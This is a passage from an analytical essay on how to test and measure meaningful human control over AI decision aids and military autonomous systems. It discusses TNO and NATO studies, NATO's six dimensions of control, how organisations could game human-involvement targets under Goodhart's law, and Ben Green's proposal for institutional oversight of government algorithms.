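Isolated false cases are also a poor test for bias, because bias may be visible only across many recommendations. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021) describes a better-suited experiment. Participants worked with either a biased or an unbiased artificial agent to decide which patients should get scarce treatment during a pandemic. A reviewer could find each of a biased agent's recommendations plausible and still approve an unfair pattern. An examiner would have to compare sets of decisions, for instance by checking whether similar patients received different treatment.

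### Tests for teams of people and machines

Much of the work on designing and testing for meaningful human control comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a senior researcher there, chairs several NATO groups on the subject. Van Diggelen (2024) notes that military organisations with a strong command hierarchy always assume human control and express it through ranks, directives and orders. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether the person with the rank also has the time and information to exercise control.

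In the procedure set out in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, researchers first work with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to write scenarios, including some in which things go wrong, and identify where values conflict. They then design ways to divide the work between people and machines. In one design, a drone surveys an area by itself until a person notices civilians and takes over. In another, before the mission, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone follows this rule. The researchers test the designs in the laboratory and revise them.

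The paper proposes three measures for these tests. "Experienced" control is how much control people feel they have, which researchers can assess through questionnaires and interviews. "Moral ability" is whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. The "values evaluation" measures whether the team's behaviour matched the person's moral values, for example by asking participants afterwards if they found the decisions ethically appropriate.

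Two of these measures rely heavily on participants' self-reports. A soldier who never noticed a mistake can sincerely report having been in control and approve of every decision. Moral ability comes closest to the conditions that mattered in the Patriot and face-recognition cases, but measuring it requires deciding how much time and knowledge are enough for a particular task.

Van Diggelen and his colleagues tried part of the procedure in virtual reality with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. Each team in the scenario had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots, with capabilities that the researchers expected real robots to have in about eight years. The researchers varied the robots' tasks and conditions, which included searching a house, working out of the soldiers' sight and losing the network connection.

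Several soldiers said that meaningful control was important, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when they could not see the robot and did not know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added a requirement to limit communication and suggested giving people more control before the mission. Increasing the proportion of decisions involving a human would have moved the design away from what these soldiers wanted.

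The trial was meant to gather feedback on an early design, and its reported findings are remarks rather than scores. With eight participants, it could not establish which design gives people more control. The participants preferred fewer approvals, but this does not show that fewer approvals would be safer.

A separate series of experiments compared designs for medical triage. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) proposed three ways to divide the task between a medical expert and an artificial agent, giving the agent a different level of autonomy in each. In the simulation, the agent explained its reasoning, and the expert worked under time pressure with too few resources for all the patients.

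Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, found that the choice of design affected how much control participants could exercise and how well they complied with ethical guidelines. When the agent carried out triage by itself, participants reported a lower moral load but judged the collaboration less believable. Their moral load may have been lower because they were deciding less, so a low load is not good evidence of control.

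Van den Bosch and colleagues propose assessing subjective, normative and moral control. Compliance with guidelines is useful to measure because an examiner can score it without knowing how each case would have turned out. An armed force could check whether an officer followed its rules when approving a target, given what the officer could see, without establishing who was in the building. That check would miss errors in the data on the officer's screen, and its value would depend on whether the rules were good.

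Researchers have suggested other measures but have not yet shown that they work in the field. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a test that can measure the degree of human control in a laboratory. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, a focus group of five experts favoured quantifying traceability, which corresponds to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The experts thought that situation awareness and performance could provide objective measures of parts of traceability, but they did not test these measures.

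Scores for individuals may also miss failures of coordination. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper on groups of people controlling several drones, calls for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness for the whole group. Two operators might each be excellent at spotting errors, yet leave a drone unwatched because each thinks the other is watching it.

### NATO's six dimensions

A NATO exploratory team has divided human control into six dimensions. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes these as matters of degree. The definitions don't give units or minimum values, but an examiner could still turn each dimension into a question and test it. The table below gives example questions, which are not part of NATO's list.

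| Dimension | A question for a test |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can the operator choose any of the available courses of action, including doing nothing? |
| Ability to affect the system | Does the system change its behaviour when the operator tells it to? |
| Time | Does the operator have as long as the task takes? |
| Understanding of the situation | Can the operator say who and what is near the target? |
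| Understanding of the system | Can the operator explain what the recommendation is based on? |
| Ability to predict | Can the operator say in advance what the system will do in an unfamiliar case? |

Asking operators to predict what the system will do is more demanding than asking whether they understand it, because the examiner can run the system and check the answer. Independent evidence, which made a large difference at the child-protection hotline and in Petrov's case, is not listed separately. An examiner would have to include it under understanding of the situation, by asking where the operator's knowledge came from.

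Boardman and McNeish also discuss "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy and gives them little or no power over the outcome. An operator with nominal control would do badly on most of the questions in the table but still have a ratio of 100 percent.

After a 2024 symposium on meaningful human control in information warfare, NATO's Science and Technology Organization was still calling for "robust evaluation metrics". On 14 January 2026, it released a report by one of its research task groups. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the group concluded that human control belongs to a complex system of people and technology and needs attention throughout a system's life. The report offers 17 possible approaches in areas such as technical design, situational awareness and training.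 A "holistic bowtie model" shows how the approaches interact at different levels, from a single human-machine system to organisations and societies.

The 17 approaches are ways of ensuring control, and an armed force could use them as a checklist when buying or introducing a system. But it could adopt all of them without finding out whether its officers catch errors. Training attendance records, for example, do not show how well an officer would handle a false recommendation.

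### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation, about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials try to use them for control.

If a government required human involvement in at least 95 percent of decisions, a force could meet the target on paper in several ways. Its software could record an approval whenever nobody objected within ten seconds. Officers could sign for the night's engagements the next morning, in a log that counted each signature as a decision. The force could also treat ten automatic attacks as the continuation of one that somebody had approved. No conspiracy would be needed, because a commander who is short of staff and has to report 95 percent by the end of the month will be tempted by whichever method takes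 the least staff time.

Reviewers can game better measures too. If they must spend at least 60 seconds on each case, some will leave the screen open for that long without reviewing the case. Under a required override rate of 12.5 percent, Unit C would score as well as Unit B with much less work. Reviewers who earn bonuses for catching planted errors may learn to recognise the planted cases without getting better at finding real errors.

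A target that combines a high rate of error detection with a low rate of wrongful rejection is harder to game than either rate alone, because reviewers can't meet it simply by becoming stricter or more lenient. The force could still choose easy test cases, so someone outside the unit should choose them and change them often. Keeping the results out of promotion decisions would also help, although it would give managers less leverage over reviewers who do badly.

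### Ben Green's case for institutional oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human review can do harm even if nobody manipulates the figures. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment, one used in American criminal justice and the other in child protection in Allegheny County. They included Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of certain decisions based on face recognition.

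Green argues that such policies have two flaws. First, they assume that people can oversee algorithms but rarely cite evidence for this, and he concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't. Second, if a law permits an algorithm on condition that a person reviews its output, and the person can't do this reliably, the law approves a faulty system without fixing it. The public gets a "false sense of security", while agencies and vendors can pass the blame to low-level staff, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

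His alternative is institutional oversight in two stages. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency must explain in writing why it is appropriate. It must also produce evidence that the proposed human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is badly suited to the task or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

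Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on agencies, which would have to show beforehand that reviewers catch enough errors. This would mean running the kinds of tests described above. At present, an agency can often point to the presence of a reviewer instead. Green does not want agencies to let algorithms decide alone, nor does he want to ban every government algorithm.

The evidence on human review is more mixed than Green's first claim might suggest, since staff at the Allegheny hotline resisted some of the tool's wrong scores. Green could fairly answer that he wants agencies to provide this sort of evidence, and that one successful hotline does not justify assuming that reviewers in courts or police stations will do the same.

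His proposal is also harder to apply to armed forces, which fall outside the main focus of his article. A military will be reluctant to publish how its targeting software fails, because an enemy could exploit the information. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could review the evidence in private, but the public would then have to trust the committee.

Someone could accept much of Green's argument and still want to keep counting human involvement. The count takes little work once a force keeps proper logs, while measuring error detection requires known answers, a second team or months of planted cases. Approval before adoption also can't show what happens after an agency cuts its staff. A fall in individual approvals may be the earliest sign that reviewers no longer do the work described in the agency's justification. An agency could report such a fall to whoever approved the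 system, but still be barred from citing a ratio of 100 percent as evidence that its reviewers are effective.
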